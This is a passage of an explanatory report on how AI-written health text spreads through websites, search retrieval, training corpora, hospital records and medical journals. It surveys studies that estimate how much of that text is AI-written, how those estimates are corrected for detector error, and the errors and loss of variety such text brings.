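# AI-written health content re-entering web corpora and retrieval systems

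## How AI-written health text gets back into AI systems

Clinics, magazines and journals publish AI-written health text, meaning text that a language model (the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) generated or substantially edited. Some of it returns to language models as source material, either when a search tool retrieves a page to answer someone's question or when a developer trains a new model on it. Either way, an error or a narrow way of describing an illness can pass from one system to the next without a clinician reading it. Researchers call the presence of AI-written text in a collection "contamination", whether or not the text is accurate.

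An early case became public in February 2023. Men's Journal, an American magazine, had published its first AI-generated article, "What All Men Should Know About Low Testosterone", with a note that the editorial team had reviewed and fact-checked it. Bradley Anawalt, chief of medicine at the University of Washington Medical Center, read the article for the news site Futurism and identified 18 errors. One was treating a low blood level of testosterone as the same thing as hypogonadism, a broader medical term. The confusion matters for treatment. *Adult Male Hypogonadism*, a review for physicians by Anawalt, O'Connor and Grossmann, recommends weight loss first where obesity is the cause, and testosterone for men whose condition is permanent or who cannot stop taking a drug that causes it.

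The publisher, The Arena Group, rewrote the article after Futurism contacted it. It acknowledged two mistakes in a note at the foot, but did not mention other changes, including the removal of a claim about milk, and left many of Anawalt's criticisms unanswered. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in the articles". The company later offered a different defence, saying that the content at fault was "the product of journalists", not a machine, because its software had drawn only on old stories from the Men's Fitness archive.

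It is unknown whether that article was ever used by another AI system. Search Engine Land's *AI generates article with 'serious' YMYL content issues* noted that it carried a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines to leave a page out of their results. The case documents only the article's publication. An invented example can show the remaining steps.

### One paragraph's journey

Suppose a small men's clinic asks a chatbot for a web page about tiredness in middle age. The chatbot writes that tiredness in a man over 45 usually means low testosterone and that hormone treatment is the first thing to try. An employee pastes the text onto the clinic's site under the clinic's name, with nothing to show that a chatbot wrote it.

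Next, a crawler finds the page. This program follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page it reaches. The set of copies from one run is called a web crawl. A search company sorts its copies into an index, which matches words and topics to pages, like the index of a book. Google tells site owners that crawling takes "a few days to a few weeks" and does not promise to include every page.

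A patient then asks an AI search tool why he is tired all the time at 50. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches for documents first and writes its answer from them. A component called the ranker orders the candidate pages by estimated relevance. The tool copies text from the top few into the model's input, next to the patient's question, and the model writes a reply, usually with links. The clinic's page is wrong but highly relevant to the question, and the ranker orders pages by relevance. If the page ranks high enough, the patient receives the chatbot's old advice with the clinic named as its source. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) estimate in *Synthetic Sources?* that about 16% of the sources cited by four live tools were AI-generated, across questions on politics, health and the environment.

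Months later, a developer may add the same page to a training corpus, the collection of text from which a model learns. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away its copies of web pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks, including 0.7 billion at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer still calls its share of the web "very, very small", as quoted in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). A Mozilla audit, which does not cover newer models, found that 64% of the language models released between 2019 and 2023 had trained on Common Crawl in some form, according to Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*.

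During training, the model adjusts billions of internal numbers to predict the text in the corpus. One clinic's paragraph changes those numbers very little, if at all, unless the same claim appears on many pages. Developers often follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as medical questions with example answers. A few hundred AI-written documents make up a much larger share of such a collection than of a web crawl.

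### Days for retrieval, months for training

OpenAI runs one crawler for ChatGPT's search features and another for training data, and a site owner can allow either one and block the other. If the owner allows both, OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both purposes.

Retrieval systems can use a page as soon as it is indexed, often within days or weeks, but the page can't affect training until the next model is trained. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as the model's training data cutoff and 9 June 2026 as its release date, a gap of about five months. A page published in February 2026 could not have influenced that model's training, though a search tool built on the model could retrieve it.

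Corrections also reach search tools sooner than trained models. If the clinic fixes its paragraph, a search tool should find the new wording once a crawler has returned. A model that learned from the old wording keeps whatever it learned until its developer retrains or replaces it, and Anthropic does not plan to retire Claude Fable 5 before June 2027. Errors that arrive through retrieval therefore tend to appear early and to be fixable by editing the web page, while errors that arrive through training appear later and remain after the page is edited.

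### Hospital records

A similar loop can form inside a hospital, even though public crawlers do not reach patient records. AI tools draft clinical notes and summaries, clinicians add them to patient records, and other AI tools read those records. A hospital or a software company may also train models on the accumulated records.

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) ran a controlled test of one half of this loop, in which models read AI-written text. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions from a database that predates AI note-writing and had a language model insert summaries of the preceding notes. Other models then read each altered record and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. For comparison, the team inserted equal lengths of copied human notes or boilerplate, which made little difference. The AI summaries did slight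 harm. When they filled half the record, an AI judge rated the main test model's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale than when copied human snippets filled the same space. That is about half the ordinary variation between two runs of the same model.

In a further control, a model reworded the copied human notes but kept their content. The measured similarity to the clinicians' own summaries did not fall, so the damage came from what the AI summaries contained, not from AI wording.

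In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added a hedged, unsupported diagnosis to a note, the kind of "cannot rule out" statement a clinician would have omitted. They counted how often it appeared in the next model's summary but not in the summary of an otherwise identical record without it. For conditions that often accompany the patient's main illness, the rate was 24.6% in the main test model and ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% in five others. The models almost always kept the hedge, and standard quality scores barely changed, so routine monitoring would probably have missed the problem. A clinician who checked 24 pairs of summaries thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the later summary, and the clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to needless tests or change the patient's care.

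The AI text in these records was synthetic and went through the cycle only once, and no one trained a model on the result. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) addresses training on AI-generated text and calls for hospitals to permanently tag AI-written text in the record so that later developers can find it.

### Why health is a hard case

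KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May and found that 29% use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Of all adults, 44% were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from chatbots. SSRS describes an earlier poll in which 32% had turned to AI for health advice over the past year, but the two polls asked different questions, so they can't be compared to show a trend.

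Publishers can also make money from AI-written health text. The Arena Group (2023) told investors that its pilot with AI-assisted fitness articles had done well on page views and revenue and had made its workflow more than ten times as efficient. Low testosterone sells even without AI: the University of Sydney's *'Masculinity crisis'* (2026) reports that social media posts promoting the condition to young men often link to sales and lack scientific evidence. A seller in that market can now produce a hundred pages for roughly what one used to cost, and has a reason to want AI systems to read them. Burns (2026) tells marketers, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model," in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, written on behalf of Common Crawl.

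Common Crawl says that a significant number of websites block its crawler, often without realising what they are shutting out. If careful publishers block it more often than sellers do, the corpus will lean towards sellers. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model whose training data lacks a revised medical recommendation will present the old one as confidently as settled knowledge. The models listed in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* have cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026. A clinic that uses an older model to write a web page today may publish, under today's date, advice that was correct two years ago. A search tool that favours recent pages could then rank that page above the older one where a medical society announced the change.

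Rare conditions are exposed because few web pages cover them. If the open web has six good pages on a metabolic disorder and three AI-written pages are added, those three make up a third of what a search tool can find. Adding three pages about influenza would make almost no difference because so many already exist.

### False content, lost variety, lost traceability

Discussions of the loop often run several harms together, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

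False content is the obvious harm, and the clinic's paragraph is an example. Besides outright inventions, it can take the form of incomplete explanations and evidence presented without its context, both of which Nan (2026) includes in a research review, *Generative AI and health misinformation*. Nan also warns that studies of earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones, which have better safeguards. People write false health pages too, so the useful comparison is between an AI-written page and whatever it displaced.

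AI-written health text can become less varied even when every sentence is true. Suppose two hundred clinics ask the same chatbot to describe a heart attack, and each gets an accurate paragraph about crushing chest pain. A description of a woman whose only symptoms are nausea and an aching jaw then becomes harder to find in the collection. Statisticians call such uncommon cases the tail of a distribution. In medicine, the tail includes rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. Repeated training on model output can make a model lose these cases, an effect known as model collapse. Retrieval can also reduce variety, without any training. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), a model answered a question from web references, and the experimenters rewrote its answers as online articles and included them among the references for the next round. The responses "collapse", in the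 word of the paper's subtitle, when the retrieved documents are the model's own. Fact-checking the articles one at a time could miss this loss of variety.

Traceability, the ability to find out where a claim came from, can be lost even before a chatbot's advice is published. DeVerna and colleagues recount the case of a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only days into his treatment. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never established what ChatGPT had told him. Publishing chatbot text on the web makes it even harder to trace, because a paragraph pasted into a clinic's website loses its link to the chatbot, and a search tool that uses the paragraph cites the clinic.

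Even when everyone admits that AI was involved, the source of an error can be unclear. In its second defence, the Arena Group blamed journalists' old articles for the errors in its AI-assisted ones, and it may have been partly right. But the label on the AI-assisted articles, as Poynter reported it, mentioned retrieval tools and an OpenAI language model only in general terms, so readers could not tell from it which sentences came from the archive and which from the model.

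When a text has no record of its origin, researchers use a detector, a program that estimates from the wording the probability that a language model wrote it. A detector cannot identify the model or recover the original conversation, and a high score is not evidence that the text is false. Most estimates of how much of the web is AI-written still depend on detectors.

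## How much of the web, and of its health text, is written by AI

A detector's count of flagged pages leaves out the AI-written pages it missed and includes the human-written pages it flagged by mistake. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it leaves unflagged. A researcher who knows both can use the flagged share to estimate the prevalence, which is the share of the collection that is AI-written.

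### From flagged pages to a true share

The flagged pages come from two sources, AI-written pages that the detector caught and human pages that it got wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

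Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. If it flags 12% of a collection, the true AI-written share is 0.10 / 0.88, or about 11.4%, which is close to the flagged share because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If it flags 3% of another collection, the true share is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 pages in that second collection, it flags 300, of which humans wrote about 198.

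False alarms therefore distort estimates most where AI text is rare, which may include the sites of public health agencies. The correction also needs error rates that hold for the pages being checked, and a rate measured on student essays may not hold for a clinic's page of opening hours, treatment descriptions and patient reviews.

### A quarter of the crawlable web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study to correct for both kinds of error, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and counted a page as AI-written if a language model had generated or revised its text. By that definition, 23.6% of pages were AI-written in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year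 after that.

To measure false alarms, the team ran its detectors on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when very little online text was AI-written, so almost every flag was a mistake. The main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from those years and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The team had set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of human text in test collections, so the false alarm rate was much higher on real web pages than in the tests. As a check, the team ran a newer commercial detector from the same company on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

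Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of AI-written web pages, so the team used test collections. Open Pangram detected 72% of the fully AI-generated English texts in one of them, but only 36% of the AI-generated texts in other languages. The team used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the prevalence together, with separate false-alarm rates for different kinds of page.

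The share of AI text varied by domain and language. In August 2026 it was an estimated 29.5% on .com domains, 20.4% on .net and 14.6% on .org, but only 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. US health agencies mostly publish on .gov, while private clinics and supplement sellers are more likely to use .com. The estimate was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English, though the second figure is much less certain because the detector performs poorly outside English.

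Visokay and colleagues also ranked domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. AI-written pages made up 11.6% of the top tier, a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, compared with 27.5% of the least-linked tier, which holds nine-tenths of all domains. The two least-linked tiers accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021, only somewhat more than their share of pages, which is about 70%. These tiers include sites for a hair salon, a roofing contractor and a dog-walking service, and would probably include a small clinic's site.

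The narrow interval around 23.6% understates the uncertainty because it depends on the assumption that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% when the team changed other settings. But in a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, and the team could not tell from the data which assumption was right. The second detector, Binoculars, did little to resolve this. In the latest snapshots, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the 23.6% estimate depends largely on Open Pangram.

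The low figures are even less reliable. The same calculation gives .gov domains an AI share of about 1.8% in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so some of the 5.8% for 2026 is probably leftover error. The four-point increase since 2021 is a better measure of the change on government sites.

### Why other counts run from 10% to 74%

Other researchers have published figures that seem to conflict with the estimate of a quarter, mostly because they counted different things and divided by different totals.

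In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) put the share at 10% in July 2026. They used the same archive and open detector as Visokay and colleagues, but only English pages. Visokay and colleagues found 32.8% for English, about three times as much. Part of the gap comes from page selection. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which removed about four in ten pages in the archive. The Pew team kept short pages and ran the detector on all of a page's text, including menus. Visokay and colleagues estimate that without their filtering, the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages.

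That is still more than 10%. The Pew figure of 10% is the raw share flagged, and according to the Pew Research Center's notes on method, that share was around 1% before ChatGPT existed. If we take 1% as the false-alarm rate and use the 72% sensitivity from the other study, the corrected Pew figure is about 12.7%. This estimate is rough because the two teams set the detector's threshold differently, but it suggests that detector error explains only a small part of the gap.

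The two studies agree much more closely on where AI text appears than on how common it is. In the Pew samples from the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The larger study found the same order but higher percentages throughout.

The age of the pages affects the estimate more than any of these factors. Many pages in a crawl are too old to have been written by a chatbot. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share flagged as AI-written rose from 10% to 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and sites that date their pages may differ from sites that don't.

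Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took the first archived copy of one page per site from the Internet Archive, month by month, and ran a commercial detector on its longest paragraph. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. This matches the Pew figure partly by coincidence, because Pew's pools everything dated from late 2022 to July 2026, while this one describes new sites at a single point more than a year before that period ended.

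*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), from the marketing agency Graphite, covers a narrower kind of page. The researchers took 55,400 English articles and listicles with publication dates and estimated the share that was mostly AI-written by averaging the results of three commercial detectors. That share reached about 50% in early 2025 and stayed there through the first quarter of 2026. The sample excluded shop listings, home pages and directories, and articles are the sort of text that people ask chatbots to write.

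The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Law, 2025) reports that 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025 contained AI-generated text, according to the company's own detector. Gandon (2026), in a post to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, relays that 2.5% of the 900,000 pages were purely AI, 71.7% were part AI and part human, and 25.8% were purely human.

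| Study | What counts as AI-written | Out of which pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Generated or revised by a model, corrected for detector error | All crawled pages with enough text, August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same | English-only pages among these | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Flagged as written or substantially edited by AI | All crawled English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
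| Bestvater and colleagues | The same | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Flagged as AI-generated or AI-assisted | New English sites, one page each, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | Mostly AI text | New English articles, early 2026 | about 50% |
| Law | Any AI text | New pages, April 2025 | 74.2% |

Graphite's finding of a plateau among new articles still conflicts with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found across all pages. The AI share of all pages can keep rising after the share of new articles levels off, because each month's new pages contain more AI text than older pages do. But if the number of new pages stays steady, the rise should slow. It would speed up only if people were publishing more pages, rewriting old ones with AI, or using AI more on pages that are not articles. Neither study tested these explanations.

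### Whole sites, and where they rank

A detector that errs on single pages can still be reliable about a whole site, because its mistakes tend to average out. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea. It filters out short pages, lists and text that repeats across the site, then takes 15 pages. Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, scores each page. A simple classifier then uses the spread of the 15 scores to classify the site's prose as mostly machine-generated or not.

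They trained the classifier on sites archived in 2014 and on copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text. In testing, it labelled 0.12% of the human sites as AI-written and missed about 1.5% of the AI ones. It also did not flag nearly any of the sites whose human text a model had only polished, so its definition of AI-written text is much stricter than the one used for the page counts above.

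The study gives two figures for how much of the web is written by AI, 20.9% in its abstract and 7.3% in its body. The 7.3% is the share of all 117,069 sites in the sample, whose pages Common Crawl archived between January 2020 and July 2026. Many of those sites are older than ChatGPT. The 20.9% covers only the newest group, the 2,839 sites whose earliest sampled page dates from the first half of 2026. The share was 2.0% among sites that first appeared in late 2022 and peaked at 25.0% among those from the first half of 2025, before falling to 20.9%. He and colleagues suspect that their detector was missing text from newer models.

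Both figures exclude sites with fewer than 15 pages of substantial English prose. This requirement removed about two-thirds of the sites that had any usable pages, and would rule out a clinic's site with a home page, a price list and four blog posts.

Older sites have changed too. He and colleagues looked at 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before ChatGPT's launch and four from after it. In 14% of them, the later pages scored as clearly more like AI text than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a difference.

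The team ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing between February and August 2025, using titles from the advice site wikiHow. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly AI-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12th compared with 11th. The queries covered how-to topics in general, and the study gives no separate result for medical ones.

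The evidence on Google is mixed. Ahrefs' *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content* found that pages in first position averaged 27.1% AI text, slightly less than the 30.9% for pages in tenth. But Google showed searchers pages with little or moderate AI text two to three times as often as pages with a lot. Graphite, citing a separate study of its own, says that mostly AI-written articles largely fail to appear in Google. These findings could be consistent if Google tolerates some AI text on a page but seldom shows pages made up almost entirely of it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell services to people who want to rank in search.

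Much of this publishing seems to be done for money. He and colleagues found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 79.6% of the mostly AI-written sites in their Common Crawl sample and on 59.9% of the others. Many belonged to ordinary local businesses with an appointment form, including plumbers and behavioural health clinics. The AI-written sites were less likely to ask readers to subscribe or donate (3.1% against 8.6%), which suggests their owners earn from single visits and don't expect readers to return.

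One group of 18 sites that shared an advertising account held more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Some site owners take over old web addresses. HackySackGame.com, for example, was an empty placeholder page in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. Readers could easily mistake such a site for an established one, and search tools that favor older domains could easily rank it as one.

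### Detectors are falling behind

In September 2026 the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder. He and colleagues made 67 sites with the new version, and their method recognised none of them, though a year earlier it had recognised nearly all the sites they made with the old version.

They then built seven test sites with each of nine recent models. The method classified every site by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol) as human-written. It missed up to 86% of the sites by Claude Sonnet 5.5, and between 0% and 29% of those by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Seven sites per model is a small sample, but the method missed all 35 sites by the first five models, so it very likely undercounts sites written by recent models.

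Better detectors exist, such as Pangram's commercial product, which correctly sorted all 1,320 pages that He and colleagues gave it. Half were blog posts from the new Wix sites and half were human-written pages from 2014. But checking 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars, so He and colleagues kept Binoculars and call their own figures lower bounds.

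An outdated sensitivity can badly distort the corrected estimate. The earlier example used a detector that flags 12% of a collection and has an assumed sensitivity of 0.90, which gives a corrected share of 11.4%. If newer models have cut its real sensitivity to 0.45, the true share is 0.10 / 0.43, or about 23%. A series of reports that kept using the old sensitivity could show AI text levelling off while it was still spreading.

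This also matters for the 23.6% estimate. The test collections behind it contain English text from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but text in other languages only from models of about 2023. The data can't rule out that the true share is higher, because Open Pangram misses more of the AI text people publish now, or lower, because its false alarms have gradually increased, as they did in the pilot.

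Graphite's plateau is less exposed to this problem, because the company tested its three detectors on articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The highest miss rate was 4.9%, for one detector on Gemini's articles. But Graphite tested only unedited articles, and a careful clinic would presumably have a person edit a chatbot's drafts.

### Health text

None of these web studies estimates what share of health pages, such as symptom pages and clinic blogs, is written by AI. Visokay et al. sorted pages by language, length, links and type of domain. He et al. sorted sites by purpose and mention health clinics only as an example. Web crawls also miss most self-published health books.

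For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They found AI use in 11.7% of health articles, compared with 9.1% of all articles. The share was higher for weather (27.7%) and science and technology (16.1%), and lower for crime and law (5.2%).

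The detector flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, so correcting for false positives would lower the health figure by only about 0.1 percentage points. The topic labels are less accurate. A language model assigned them and agreed with human readers 77% of the time, so some of the "health" articles were about something else.

Articles with AI use also vary in how much of the text AI wrote. Across all subjects, 43% of them were mixtures of human and AI text, and the detector cannot show whether the reporter had asked for a whole section or a tidier paragraph. Readers seldom find out either. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found a disclosure of AI use in only seven.

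AI use varied more with the size of the newspaper than between health and other news. Papers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of their articles, and smaller papers in 9.3%. If small papers run more general health advice than large ones, that could explain some of the gap between 11.7% and 9.1%.

The newspaper figure is a poor guide to health websites, because newspapers have editors and the articles are now more than a year old. A commercial health page is more like the .com pages in the crawl, of which 29.5% were AI-written by August 2026. If it is in English and on a site that few others link to, it also belongs to two other groups with above-average rates. My best guess is that well over 12% of such pages are AI-written, but health could differ from other subjects in either direction. Clinics may worry more about liability than hair salons do and so use AI less, or they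 may have more to gain from a long blog and so use it more.

### Are the AI-written pages less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether AI text makes the web less reliable, which prevalence alone does not show. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual error.

The researchers used a language model to extract up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty people recruited online then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, disputed or impossible to settle. The researchers compared each month's share of refuted claims with its amount of AI text. Months with more AI text tended to have a slightly lower share of refuted claims, but the correlation was weak (−0.19, p = 0.27) and could easily be due to chance.

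This test could have detected only a strong effect. Each checker handled five articles, for a total of about 250 assignments over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. Some of these were repeats to see whether checkers agreed. With 33 monthly averages, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The test also compared months, so it does not show whether the AI-written pages had more errors than the human-written pages published in the same month.

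The result is also hard to apply to health because the extraction step kept specific claims, such as dates and statistics, and dropped vague statements and opinions. A page that recommends hormone treatment before weight loss, or leaves out a warning about a drug interaction, could do harm without containing any claim of the kind the checkers saw. The checkers also had no stated medical training. The result counts against a dramatic collapse in accuracy across the web up to mid-2025, but it is very weak evidence about medical advice.

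Russell and colleagues made the more direct comparison by checking 100 published newspaper articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. The sample covered news in general and excluded articles that mixed human and AI writing. Newspapers that publish fully AI-generated articles may also be the ones that check their articles least, which would explain part of the difference.

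Dolezal and colleagues did find a loss of variety. They converted each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the pages were to one another. AI-written pages were 33% more similar to each other than human pages were, and months with more AI text tended to have more similar pages overall (a correlation of 0.47). The similarity scores were low for both AI pages (0.070) and human pages (0.053), as one would expect from pages on all kinds of subjects. A collection of pages about one disease would be a better test of whether unusual cases are disappearing.

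## AI-written text in medical journals and encyclopedias

AI developers and search companies value journals and encyclopedias because they check what they publish, at least in principle. Their text is also easy to collect. PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers, offers millions of articles for bulk download. A false claim in one of those articles could spread further than the same claim on a clinic's blog, and readers would have more reason to believe it.

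Some researchers measure AI text in journals by running a detector over whole articles, and others count the words that language models overuse.

### Running a detector over whole articles

In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles published in JAMA Network Open, an open-access medical journal, between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector estimated the probability that more than 10% of each article's text was AI-generated, and the team counted an article as containing AI text if that probability was at least 50%.

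By this measure, the share rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. The journal publishes fewer than 200 such articles a month, so the last figure is based on about 20 flagged articles. The upward trend over the whole period was still clear. In the months before ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles, almost certainly by mistake.

Invited commentaries, in which an expert explains what a new study means, had the highest share over the full period, at 6.7%, compared with 2.2% for original research and 1.4% for research letters. Authors disclosed using a language model to help with the writing in only 15 of the 7,251 articles, and the detector flagged just six of those. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to cross the 10% threshold, or the detector may have missed it.

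In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran a different detector on papers from 13 major journals and got a similar result. Papers from 2021 to 2024 contained almost no detectable AI text, but 12.4% of those from 2025 had at least one passage that the detector classified as AI-written.

### Counting excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, later published in Science Advances, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) adapted a method that epidemiologists use to estimate deaths from a pandemic. Epidemiologists compare the deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues applied the same comparison to words in 15.1 million abstracts from the biomedical index PubMed. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts containing it in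 2021 and 2022, extended that trend to 2024, and compared the prediction with the actual share.

In abstracts from 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that a language model had processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. During the Covid pandemic, the words that became much more common were about the subject, such as "lockdown". In 2024 they were almost all style words such as "underscores", which a new disease would not explain, and two-thirds were verbs.

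Any single word appears in only some of the AI-edited abstracts, so the team counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. For a set of 291 rarer words, the share of abstracts was 13.6 percentage points above the prediction. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", it was 13.4 points above. Averaging the two results, the team estimated that a language model had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

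The true share is higher because the excess leaves out abstracts that a model edited without adding any of the listed words, as well as edited abstracts that would have contained one of the words anyway.

An update from the same group, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrects for the second reason. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in PubMed Central contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 points. But AI editing could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the share of abstracts with AI editing must be at least 17/67, or 25%. In general:

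share with AI editing ≥ (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The minimum equals the true share of AI-edited texts if every such text contains at least one word from the list. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for sets of words large enough to come close to meeting this condition, and treated the result as an estimate of the true share instead of a minimum.

They applied the method to 1.2 million papers with introduction, methods, results and discussion sections. The estimate for abstracts in 2024 was 31%, more than double the earlier minimum, though the two studies drew on different collections. By December 2025 it was 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

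The 89% includes every paper in which a model wrote or edited any part. For someone building a training corpus, the share of passages affected is more useful. About 40% of random 255-word passages from full papers showed signs of AI editing in December 2025. The share was 68% in discussion sections, where authors interpret their findings, and 32% in methods sections.

The expected share is the weak point because nobody can observe how people would have written in 2025 without language models. Authors may have picked up "crucial" from reading AI text, or learned to avoid "delves". When the word list is long, a small error in the expected share can change the estimate a lot. Words from the list that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries appeared in 95% of the 2025 papers, against roughly 84% expected, which gives an estimate of about 68%. If human habits alone had raised the expected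 share to 89%, the estimate would fall to about 55%. The team tested its method on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two points, but human vocabulary in the simulation never changed. Better support comes from a survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used language models for help with writing.

### Editing and invention

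The estimated AI share of journal articles in 2025 was around 12% based on the detectors and 77% for the whole year based on word counts. Part of this gap comes from the choice of journals, since JAMA Network Open and the 13 journals in the other detector study are more selective than PubMed Central as a whole. The authors' countries also matter, since the word-count estimate for 2025 was 39% for papers from the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom, but 82% for China and 85% for South Korea.

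Much of the rest probably comes from the difference between editing and drafting. A model used to polish a paragraph may add a few characteristic words without changing enough for a detector to call the passage AI-written. In a survey of 5,229 researchers in spring 2024, listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. The differences between countries fit this explanation, since authors who write in a second language benefit most from editing. Kobak and colleagues point out that these authors may also be less likely to notice and delete a model's odd word choices. If so, the method exaggerates the differences.

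Neither method can distinguish sentences edited with AI from sentences invented by it. A study of journal policies by He and Bu has the same limitation, according to The Scientist. The study found that most articles with suspected AI text did not disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy, so readers can't rely on authors to say how they used AI.

The distinction between editing language and inventing content matters more than the totals. In the hospital-record experiment described earlier, rewording human notes did no measurable harm to the next model's summary, while AI summaries with different content did. If most AI use in journals is language editing, the literature could be about as accurate as before even at 89%, though more uniform in style. To find out how much content is invented, researchers can most easily check the references.

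### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, giving them plausible titles, real researchers' names and recent dates. Topaz and colleagues searched for such references in 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in The Lancet. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software looked up each reference's identifier, compared the title on record with the one cited, and searched four databases for any cited title that did not match. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained its title.

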